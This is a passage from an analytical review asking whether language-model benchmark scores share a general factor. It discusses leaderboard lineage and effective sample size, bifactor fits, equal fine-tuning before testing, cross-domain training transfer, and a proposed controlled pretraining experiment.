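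Model families also differ in the quality of their training data and in their post-training. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) give each family its own starting level for each skill in *Sloth*, a related scaling model, and say that this level absorbs such hidden factors. If one company filters its data better and also spends more on post-training, its models may beat expectations in mathematics, coding and instruction following for reasons unrelated to each other. Cai and colleagues list post-training and the mix of training data among the factors that future models should include.

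Adjusting for a benchmark score as well can help show whether what remains is general. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared tests written for a particular language with tests translated into it, and removed the effects of model size and of scores on Belebele, a multilingual reading comprehension test. Several pairs of tests still correlated strongly, but SwedishFacts correlated only weakly with its translated counterpart. The pairs that still correlated must share something beyond measured size and what Belebele measures, such as subject knowledge or test format. The weak correlation for SwedishFacts suggests that not all tests share it equally.

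Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, is another possible common cause. The same model can often score higher on mathematics, coding and science questions if it generates a longer chain of reasoning first. Its parameter count and release date stay the same, so adjusting for them does not remove the gain. Keeping one row per model, as Zhu did in one analysis, does not equalise how much different models reason. The analysis plan included a check that treated reasoning effort as a second measure of scale, but Zhu did not run it.

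## Evidence on shared ancestry, training data and recipes

Many models on an open leaderboard are closely related, and adjusting for size and release date does not account for this. Anyone can download a base model such as Llama-3-8B and submit a fine-tuned version, a merge that combines the weights of several fine-tuned versions, or a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely. A model's lineage is its descent from a particular base model, developer or body of training data.

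In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues traced the ancestry of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's "base model" column usually lists another fine-tuned version, so they used model names, architectures and parameter counts instead. They identified the original base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 entries. Qwen2.5-14B alone had 332 descendants.

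### How many independent models are there?

Suppose a leaderboard has 4,000 entries in 100 clusters of 40, where each cluster descends from one base model. Scores on a benchmark correlate at 0.5 between two models in the same cluster and at 0 between clusters. For estimating an average score, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{4{,}000}{1+39\times0.5}\approx195$$

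where $n$ is the number of entries, $m$ the cluster size and $\rho$ the correlation within clusters. The 4,000 entries carry about as much information on the mean as 195 unrelated models. More fine-tunes of the same base models would hardly help. With 400 entries per cluster, the table would have 40,000 rows and an effective sample size of just under 200.

Factor analysis uses correlations, which clustering affects somewhat less. If two benchmarks are unrelated but each has the same clustering, the 0.5 is squared in the formula, and the effective sample size is 4,000/(1 + 39 × 0.25), or 372. Chance correlations would then usually fall within ±0.10, compared with ±0.03 for 4,000 independent models. Parallel analysis, which assumes the models are independent, would also set its threshold for keeping factors too low.

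The effective sample size for the mean is even smaller when clusters are uneven in size. If half of the 4,000 entries descended from one base model and the rest came in clusters of 40, it would be about 8.

Shared ancestry can also change the size of a correlation. Suppose half of each benchmark's variance lies between lineages and half within them. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across lineage averages but at 0.3 among the descendants of any one base model, they correlate at 0.6 across all the models. All three correlations are correct, but they measure different relationships, and a first component computed from all the models' scores combines the relationships between and within lineages.

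### Correcting for common descent

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. If ten related species all have large brains and long lives, they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, so they count as closer to one piece of evidence than ten. One remedy is to compare pairs of sister species, because the differences within each pair arose after the two species split and are independent of the differences within other pairs. Another is to use the family tree to estimate how similar each pair of species should be, and include those expected similarities in the regression. Linguists often take one language from each family, or give each family its own term in the statistical model.

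Fine-tuned models could take the place of sister species, but their ancestry wouldn't form a simple tree. A merged model has several parents, and a developer can train one model on another's answers, which is closer to borrowing than to descent.

The leaderboard studies discussed here sort models into groups rather than arranging them in a tree. Cai and colleagues use a scaling model that adjusts for model size and training tokens and gives each model family a set of hidden skill levels that its members share. They prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if the number of models in each family stays fixed. But their method treats families as independent, whereas a tree could place related families on neighbouring branches.

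### A general factor next to specific ones

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call related entries "pseudo-replication" and warn that they make results look more precise than they are and skew them towards the dominant model families. The study covers 4,287 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025 and uses their answers to individual questions from the leaderboard's six benchmarks. These are MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR, the hardest level of MATH, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

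Their preferred structure is a bifactor model. Each question depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark:

$$y^*_{ij}=\lambda_j\,g_i+\mu_j\,s_{i,k(j)}+e_{ij}$$

Here $y^*_{ij}$ is model $i$'s underlying tendency to get question $j$ right, $g_i$ is its general factor, and $s_{i,k(j)}$ is its factor for the benchmark that contains the question. The seven factors are uncorrelated by assumption. A model that does better on IFEval than its general factor predicts has a high IFEval factor.

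Hardy and colleagues compared this with five other structures. They drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times with new draws. The table gives median results. Fit is the comparative fit index, and Hardy and colleagues give 0.95 as the usual threshold. Scores for predicting left-out answers run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

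| Structure | Fit to the correlations | Prediction of left-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Six benchmark factors that depend on a general one | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors, no general one | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The first row is quite convincing evidence that the benchmarks are related. The case for a general factor over six correlated abilities is weaker, because the two structures in the middle fit equally well. Hardy and colleagues attribute poor prediction in the more flexible structures to overfitting. I doubt this explains the 0.55, because six freely correlated factors can reproduce anything the structure in the row above can, and they add only a few parameters to a fit based on thousands of models.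 A problem in estimating or scoring the factors seems more likely.

The benchmark labels also matter less than the equation implies. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the bifactor model's pooled fit fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the single-factor model's 0.76. Much of the advantage of specific factors therefore comes from the flexibility they add.

### Contributors, architectures and deployment types

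A second analysis splits the variance in whole-benchmark scores among four sources and their combinations. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43%. Contributor accounts for about 9%, architecture for 4%, and deployment type, such as whether a model had chat training, for 2%.

Difficulty doesn't affect correlations, so it can be ignored here. Of the remaining 57% of the variance, 27 percentage points come from terms that move all of a model's scores together, 15 come from terms that move some benchmarks relative to others, and 15 are unexplained. By this calculation, nearly half of the variance between models is common to all six benchmarks, and the contributor term alone accounts for about a third of that common variance.

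That is consistent with developers' recipes acting as a common cause, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The contributor label also reflects how well people documented a model and whether it stayed available, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading it as the effect of particular people. Some combinations of architecture, contributor and deployment type may contain only one model, in which case the analysis cannot separate the combination's effect from that model's own strength.

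Controlling for contributor and deployment type leaves a good deal of shared ancestry in the data, because these labels don't identify which base model a model came from. One contributor may fine-tune several base models, and hundreds of contributors may fine-tune the same one. Architecture doesn't identify the base model either, because many developers use the Llama architecture without Llama's weights, as Jin and colleagues note.

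### What a reliability of 0.97 measures

In a third analysis, Hardy and colleagues regress the seven factors on model size, accounting for contributor and deployment type. The general factor rises by 1.05 units for every tenfold increase in parameters. They estimate the reliability of this slope at 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the slope of the raw benchmark scores.

Both reliabilities have the form

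$$\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\tau^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope and $\tau^2$ the variance around it. But $\tau^2$ is a different quantity in each. For the raw scores, it covers variation in the slope between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types, and the standard deviation is about 94% of the average slope. For the general factor, it covers variation between random draws of questions, and the standard deviation is about 18% of the slope. A footnote in the paper describes the two measures as "not directly exchangeable". The gap between 0.97 and 0.53 is therefore poor evidence that the general factor removes the noise in the raw scores. Nearly a third of the instability in the raw slope comes from differences between benchmarks, which a slope for a single factor cannot show at all.

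The 0.97 still shows that the link between size and the general factor doesn't depend on a few odd questions. Hardy and colleagues conclude more broadly that a strong general factor is "real and stable across item perturbations" (an item is a question). Their evidence supports the claim of stability. However, every draw uses the same models and the same six benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how the factor would change with other benchmarks or a different set of released models. The comparison of the six structures also doesn't correct for related entries. Only the second and third analyses attempt that.

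Stability alone doesn't show that the general factor is "real". If compute improved six separate skills, new sets of questions from the same six benchmarks would still give nearly the same general factor, and the factor's slope on model size would be just as steady. The data also include only open models, none submitted after March 2025.

Controlling for contributor and deployment type changed which models ranked highest. Models' ranks on the general factor correlated at 0.86 with their leaderboard ranks, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues see this as a sign of noise in the leaderboard. If some contributors train better models, though, the controls may also have removed real differences in capability.

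### Looking within one base model

Jin and colleagues group the models on the leaderboard by base model. Models with the same base had the same pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text), and most have the same number of parameters. If the first component came only from differences in pretraining compute, it should nearly disappear within each group.

The first component accounts for 76% of the variance in scores across the whole leaderboard. Among models derived from the same base model, it accounts for between 63% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 91% (Gemma-2-9B) across the eight most common base models.

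The percentages are hard to interpret, which weakens what appears to be some of the strongest evidence that the dominant component is more than a proxy for scale. Jin and colleagues seem to have analysed raw accuracies, because they explain that the components give less weight to GPQA and MuSR on account of their low scores. In raw scores, one benchmark with a wide spread can produce a large first component by itself. For example, if fine-tuned versions of one base model had a standard deviation of 20 points on IFEval and 5 points on each of the other five benchmarks, with no correlations between benchmarks, IFEval would supply 400 of the 525 units of variance, or 76%.

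Something like this may well be happening. Jin and colleagues later fit a causal model to four of the base models, in which instruction following has about 2.6 to 5.9 times as much independent variation as the other two capabilities. A PCA of standardised scores within each base model would show how much of the first component is general.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks within a lineage could also come from a few models that were damaged by fine-tuning and do badly on everything. When Jin and colleagues removed fine-tuned models whose average score was below their base model's, the variance on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro fell considerably.

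The direction of the components gives clearer evidence that lineage matters. Jin and colleagues took the space spanned by the first three components for each base model and measured the cosine distance between each pair of spaces, which is 0 when the two coincide. Five of the eight base models were within 0.03 of one another. The other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were 0.23 to 0.36 from those five, though Gemma and Mistral were close to each other.

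A table that mixes base models can hide differences in their components. When the researchers grouped models by size and amount of training data, small models with a lot of data stood apart from the other three groups. Checking individual base models showed that this was a coincidence, not evidence that the ratio of data to size changes the structure of capability. The three similar groups were mixtures of base models with quite different components.

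Jin and colleagues hid some of the scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B, then predicted them using either the whole leaderboard or only the other descendants. In one version of the test, they kept three of the six benchmarks complete and hid half of the scores on the other three. Using only the descendants gave lower errors for 19 of the 20 possible choices of complete benchmarks, and by more than a quarter for 16 of them. Adding over 4,000 rows from the rest of the leaderboard made the predictions worse, so the relationships between benchmarks must differ somewhat from one lineage to another.

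### A proposed causal order

Jin and colleagues also try to work out which capabilities influence which. They treat the base model as a common cause of every capability and fine-tuning as an intervention that changes one capability, possibly with knock-on effects. PCA returns uncorrelated components and so cannot represent one capability raising another. Their model links three capabilities in a fixed order:

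$$z_1=a\,\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=w_{21}z_1+b\,\varepsilon_2,\qquad z_3=w_{31}z_1+w_{32}z_2+c\,\varepsilon_3$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are separate sources of variation, such as different fine-tuning choices. The weights can vary between base models, while the order of the capabilities and their relation to the benchmarks must stay the same. The method has three steps:

1. For each base model, find three independent sources that could have produced its descendants' scores.
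2. Try every way of matching the sources across base models, and look for one set of three capabilities that fits the equations above in all of them.
3. Keep the match that leaves the sources closest to independent.

The differences between base models help to identify the capabilities, because each base model shows the same three under different weights.

The first capability matches BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro ($R^2$ = 0.96 for each), the second matches IFEval (0.92), and the third matches MATH (1.00). Jin and colleagues interpret the order as general ability, then instruction following, then mathematics. A general capability at the root would fit the view that one ability supports the rest.

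This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that scores are linear in the capabilities and that the sources are independent and not normally distributed. If fine-tuners who add instruction data also tend to add mathematics data, the sources are not independent, and a shared recipe can look like one capability causing another. Jin and colleagues also chose the four base models that fitted best, leaving out Qwen2-7B even though its components were nearly the same.

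The capability identified as first in the hierarchy depends on both the models and the benchmarks. Adding two more base models changed it from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. On an older version of the leaderboard with different benchmarks, the order was truthfulness, general reasoning, then mathematics. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained after the two base models were added.

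They tested that link by fine-tuning models on instruction-following data built from IFEval. The last column below is calculated from their fitted weights and the changes they observed.

| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after | Predicted gain in MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% | About 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% | About 12 points |
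| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% | About 11 points |

The two Qwen models improved in mathematics, the direction the proposed link implies, but by less than half of what the causal model predicts. Llama-3-8B did not improve. With only one reported result per base model, the small gains could also be partly due to chance. The researchers suggest that better instruction following may simply help a model give its answer in the format that MATH requires.

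### Shared mistakes are not shared factors

Models with different base models can still resemble one another because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for such resemblance by measuring how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If they picked among the wrong options at random, they would agree on a third of these questions when there are four options and a ninth when there are ten.

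Agreement is substantially higher between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are each accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a related measure that also counts agreement on right answers and accounts for the probabilities that models assign to each option. Both measures correct for accuracy, so two strong models don't look alike merely because both get most questions right.

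The result for developers and architectures suggests that a cluster of related models can include more than one base model. If so, keeping one row per base model would still overstate the number of independent models. The result for accurate models may have other explanations, since strong models mostly fail on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option, or on questions with a mistake in the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong options may be closer to correct than others.

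Agreement on single questions does not imply that benchmarks correlate. If all models learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages, any two that missed a question might always choose the same wrong option. Mathematics and coding benchmarks would still have zero correlation if the number of questions a model missed on one were unrelated to the number it missed on the other. Conversely, if one ability determined both scores but models chose among the wrong options at random, the benchmarks would correlate strongly while agreement on errors stayed at chance. A score matrix records only how many answers were right, so the choice of wrong option does not affect the factor analysis.

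### Differences in data and recipes

Training data that every model shares cannot make benchmark scores correlate, because correlations come only from differences between models. Differences in training data can produce correlations in the same way as pooling two generations of models. If half of the models learned from a better dataset that raises their scores on every benchmark by two standard deviations (measured within each half), and scores within each half are uncorrelated, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5 across all the models.

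Jin and colleagues report that scores on most of MMLU's 57 subjects correlate highly, even for subjects that seem unrelated. They think the likely reason is that larger training sets contain more material on every discipline. They describe the result as a single "knowledge" factor, but it could equally be 57 separate bodies of knowledge that grow together as training sets get larger.

Post-training recipes seem to have the opposite effect, raising scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others. Using the leaderboard, Jin and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning raises IFEval by 13.9 points and MATH by 3.7 on average, but lowers MMLU-Pro by 4.4 and GPQA by 2.2. They caution that these are causal effects only if people don't choose base models to suit the task, which they doubt. Hardy and colleagues similarly find that, after adjusting for model size and contributor, models submitted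 with a chat template, the fixed format for conversations, score 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor.

If these estimates are roughly right, a table of models with varied pretraining and similar recipes should have a larger first factor than a table of models with similar pretraining and varied recipes. Recipes can also leave their mark on later components, as the one that separates Claude models from their competitors may show. (Training for particular benchmarks is a separate matter, and experiments can test it more directly.)

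A recipe can still make scores on different benchmarks correlate if it teaches something that many benchmarks reward by accident. Hardy and colleagues give the example of keeping to the expected answer format. If this habit varies across models with variance $\sigma^2$ and affects scores on two questions with strengths $b_1$ and $b_2$, it adds $b_1b_2\sigma^2$ to the covariance between those scores, even if one question is about physics and the other about a short story. All six of their structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate, so the structures may omit some influence of this kind. Regrading the same answers with a scorer that ignores format would show how much of the correlation between benchmarks depends on format.

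## What training experiments show

Test scores from released models can't show whether better mathematics training also improves coding, because developers often improve training in both subjects for the same release. Researchers can find out by changing only one part of a model's training and seeing which scores rise or fall. Any difference in the scores then comes from that change or from random variation between training runs.

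### Preparing models for the test

A benchmark score partly depends on how well the developer has prepared the model for that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this preparation "training on the test task". A developer can do it without leaked test questions, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or by choosing the datasets that give higher benchmark scores.

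They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. For each benchmark they fitted

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $r$ is the guessing rate and $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

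Fine-tuning older models on the task data also created the lead deliberately. The fine-tuned models scored about 9 points higher than untouched copies on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference.

Such preparation can make a general factor larger or smaller. Practice with multiple-choice questions raises scores on many benchmarks at once. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC Challenge (school science) or HellaSwag (common sense) in their usual format, but led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. When newer models lead on several benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks correlate. Preparing for a single benchmark raises only that score, which weakens the correlations.

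Scores also followed compute more closely after equal preparation. Among the older models, the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance in MMLU accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Two benchmarks that each followed compute as closely as in the second case would correlate at about 0.95 even if they had nothing else in common.

### One factor after equal preparation

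Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models come from six families, have at most 14 billion parameters and all predate 2025. For each pair of model and benchmark, the researchers did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the benchmark's own training questions for five passes, adjusting only a small set of added weights.
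2. They repeated this at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.
3. They tested that version on the benchmark's test questions.

The experiment produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, it was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Benchmarks from different subjects now agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same subject.

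The first component grew as well, both across all the models and within each family large enough to analyse.

| Models | First component's share of total variance, before and after | Rank agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 70%, 86% | 0.52, 0.76 |
| Qwen (26) | 74%, 93% | 0.57, 0.79 |
| Gemma (8) | 58%, 92% | 0.43, 0.77 |
| Llama (8) | 69%, 90% | 0.51, 0.65 |
| Pythia (8) | 61%, 89% | 0.25, 0.88 |
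| Yi (7) | 48%, 67% | 0.25, 0.30 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that one latent factor dominates model potential, their term for how well a model can do after adaptation. On this interpretation, models have already seen different amounts of benchmark-like material, which hides the factor and creates much of the apparent variety of skills.

Fine-tuning might have created the common ranking rather than revealed it, so they checked against perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and research abstracts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, the perplexity ranking before any fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it. Much of the common order was therefore already there. (For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, probably because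 instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.)

The choice of benchmarks somewhat favours the conclusion. The researchers dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, failed to improve with fine-tuning. They also dropped PAWS, a test of paraphrases, because its ranking of the models before fine-tuning correlated negatively with the rankings from almost every other benchmark. An unusual prompt may be the cause, as they suggest, but excluding such benchmarks makes it more likely that the rest will all correlate positively (a positive manifold).

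### What scale alone would produce

Preparing models equally does not remove their differences in scale. Given the shares of 70% and 86%, the average correlation between benchmarks was at most 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.85 after. If all the correlations were equal, fine-tuning could have produced this rise by removing about 62% of the variance specific to single benchmarks, without changing the common variance. Differences in compute could account for all of that common variance.

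The Pythia family shows the effect of scale most clearly. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. After fine-tuning, their rankings agreed more closely than those of any other family, and their first component explained 89% of the variance. Differences in size are enough to produce scores that vary mostly along one dimension. These scores don't show whether the larger models have more of a single ability or are separately better at each of the 24 tasks.

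Results from a single family are especially likely to look one-dimensional. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family, the smaller components tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, as the first does, though less closely. If extra compute moves a model along several dimensions in fixed proportions, the members of one family lie close to a line. A PCA of that family then finds one large component, even if the same scores would suggest several abilities in a table with more varied models. The 93% for Qwen, whose models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, is therefore also what we would expect if the scores rose together because of compute.

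Comparing models of similar size is a better test, and Zhang and colleagues report one in an appendix.

| Parameters | Rank agreement before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1–2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2–3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6–7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7–8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9–10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

After fine-tuning, agreement within each group is lower than for all the models together. The researchers say this is expected because removing differences in size removes the main signal. Compute still varies within the groups. The smallest group spans an elevenfold range of sizes, and the group with 6 to 7 billion parameters contains four Yi models and one Pythia model that had about a tenth of their training compute. If the Pythia model came last on every benchmark and the four Yi models were in random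 order, the average agreement would be 0.40, compared with the reported 0.42.

This is good evidence that scale accounts for much of the dominant factor after fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out other shared influences. Similar models are harder to rank reliably, so noise lowers the agreement within each group. Fine-tuning also raised agreement in all six groups, which supports the view that unequal preparation had hidden some common order. In the Yi family, where the largest compute budget is less than twice the smallest, the first component still explains 67% of the variance, compared with about 30% expected for seven models with unrelated scores on 24 benchmarks. However, the Yi models differ in size and instruction tuning, and one unusually weak model among the seven could produce much of the excess.

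Equal preparation is also not well defined, because its effect can depend on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose using reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, then gets a reward on the others whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts at the same question.

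This method also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. It nearly eliminated a 27-point average gap between a base model and versions that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. But models trained on a stronger model's answers kept their lead, so familiarity alone does not explain every advantage from later training.

It is still an open question what the dominant factor is. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang calls this the more interesting question and lists scale, data quality, architecture and optimisation as possible contributors.

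### Does training in one domain help in others?

If models draw on a general ability, training that strengthens it in one domain should raise scores in others. The oldest evidence of this kind for language models comes from experiments with code in pretraining. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that adding code improved results on most reasoning tasks, including tasks unrelated to code. A model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on code did better on them than a model with 13 billion trained without it.

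Later studies report a more mixed pattern. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that more code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks with strictly structured output, but worsened it on some tasks that need knowledge of language or the world. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine data mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. For models with 240 million parameters, accuracy on common-sense benchmarks tended to fall as the share of code rose (correlation −0.86). But code helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others of the same kind, and several effects reversed at a different model size.

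*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used a much larger collection of training text, 10 trillion tokens in seven domains. When the researchers reduced the text from one domain, they added text from the others to keep the total the same. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on knowledge, and those trained on more mathematics tended to improve less in general reasoning.

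These losses don't rule out a shared ability, because adding text from one domain at a fixed budget means removing text from another. Suppose each unit of text adds 10 points to its own domain's benchmark and 4 to every other benchmark. Moving one unit from knowledge to mathematics then raises the mathematics score by 6 points, lowers the knowledge score by 6 and leaves the coding score unchanged, even though mathematics text helps on every benchmark. Adding mathematics text without removing anything avoids this tradeoff but increases total compute, which could raise the other scores by itself.

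*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) keeps 70% of the training text fixed as Python code and varies the rest. It tests separately whether models can learn a task and whether learning it helps them write code. For 14 of 27 tasks, models predicted the task's text better when they trained on more of it, but this improvement may not carry over to anything else.

Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test in one respect, because it starts from an already pretrained model and researchers don't have to remove any pretraining text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science scores rose when models trained on other domains, while logic, simulation and table-question scores improved little unless models trained on those domains directly. *When Domains Interact* (2026)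 found much the same with one 4-billion-parameter model, whose mathematics scores improved with training on any of four domains, while its logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training in their own domains.

By contrast, mathematics training helped with puzzles in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), but it often made coding worse. Training on code hurt a base model's performance in other domains but improved that of its instruction-tuned version. Part of the harm to the base model came from answer format, because the rigid style of the code data made its answers to other questions harder to extract.

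Training on other subjects can improve a model's mathematics, which is hard to explain if every skill improves separately. But a single ability would not easily explain why the same training can help one domain and have no effect on another, or even harm it. Reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model to use what it already knows, as *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests, noting that the domains that gained most are also well represented in pretraining. Repeating the transfer experiments after preparing models equally for every test would show how much of the gain comes from familiarity.

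### Suites of models trained alike

A factor analysis of models trained with equal compute on different data would test the shared-compute account more directly. A literature search found no such published analysis, although suitable models exist. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds (which set the initial weights and the order of the data). They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Models of the same size that completed training had the same compute budget, and all the 1-billion-parameter models completed training.

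The analysis would have to use one model size at a time. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that size explains 97.6% of the variance in how well the final models predict a standard body of web text. Within a size, the recipe explains 99.2% of the remaining variance. A first component from the whole suite would therefore probably reflect scale, and recipe differences would barely show in it.

At a single model size, there are only 25 recipes to compare, so correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 would be compatible with zero, and even ten unrelated benchmarks would give a first component with over a fifth of the variance. Many of the recipes are also variants of the same few datasets. Scores vary by chance too. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds was up to 2 points on most tasks. An analyst could correlate one seed's score on the first benchmark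 with another seed's score on the second, so that a single lucky run couldn't raise both.

Models that differ only in their random seed would show how much correlation between test scores arises by chance. *Pythia*'s developers decided against training such a set, and *Pythia* (2023) estimated that the compute for 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. PolyPythias, a later project, released several such sets. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses ten seeds of a 410-million-parameter model and 25 of the 1-billion-parameter DataDecide models, one for each data recipe, but it studies bias rather than correlations between scores.

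Even when models are trained with equal compute, their scores can share a common cause, such as data quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures a dataset's value as a compute multiplier, where a multiplier of 2 means that a model needs half the compute to reach the same performance. If the best recipes in DataDecide simply filter out more bad text of every kind, they will raise many scores together, just as extra compute would.

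### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Fixing compute and varying the mixture of domains wouldn't be enough. In the earlier example of transfer between domains, recipes that divide one budget in different ways would make the benchmarks correlate slightly negatively, at about −0.11 with ten domains, however much each domain helped the others. The experiment should vary the quality of each domain's text and keep the amounts the same:

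1. Divide the training text into ten domains and prepare an ordinary and a better version of each, with equal numbers of tokens.
2. For each of 100 recipes, toss a coin for every domain to decide which version to use.
3. Train one model per recipe, with the same size and number of tokens, and repeat some recipes with new seeds.
4. Test all the models on a broad battery that includes tasks no domain covers, both directly and after equal fine-tuning.

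Fixing size and tokens separately matters because *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that the best way to divide compute between them depends on the skill. The coin tosses ensure that better mathematics text doesn't tend to come with better legal text, as it does when one developer filters everything well. If improving a domain helped only its own benchmark, the benchmarks would be uncorrelated. With no noise, the first component would depend on transfer as follows:

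| Gain on other benchmarks, as a share of the gain in the improved domain | Correlation between benchmarks | First component's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.53 | 58% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 87% |

A dominant factor here would be strong evidence against the idea that the tests measure separate skills that merely share a compute budget. The pattern of gains could then help distinguish a single ability from other kinds of overlap. For example, one unit of a single ability might add 10 points in mathematics, 8 in coding and 5 in knowledge. Better legal text that adds 4 points in coding should then add 5 in mathematics and 2.5 in knowledge. Better medical text might add half as much, but in the same proportions.

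| Explanation | Gains on other benchmarks when one domain improves | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | On all of them, in fixed proportions | Gains remain |
| Overlapping skills, grouped by subject | Mainly on related benchmarks | Gains remain |
| Separate skills with shared compute | None | Still none |
| Habits such as answer format | On benchmarks that reward the habit | Gains mostly disappear |

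Thomson's model with random overlap would give the same proportions as a single ability, so even this experiment couldn't distinguish the two. A lack of transfer would also be less conclusive if the better text only added facts, because a model could learn those without any change in general ability. The better versions should therefore include harder reasoning as well as more information.

Available compute limits the size of the models. By the usual estimate, training 100 models with 1 billion parameters would take roughly as much compute as all of DataDecide, which used about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Models this small rarely solve coding or mathematics problems. Magnusson and colleagues got a clearer signal by measuring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. With that measure, small models' results predicted which recipe would do better on coding in larger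 models about 80% of the time. For mathematics, the predictions worked only when the larger models were scored with the same measure, so a result in mathematics might not hold for the accuracy scores on leaderboards.
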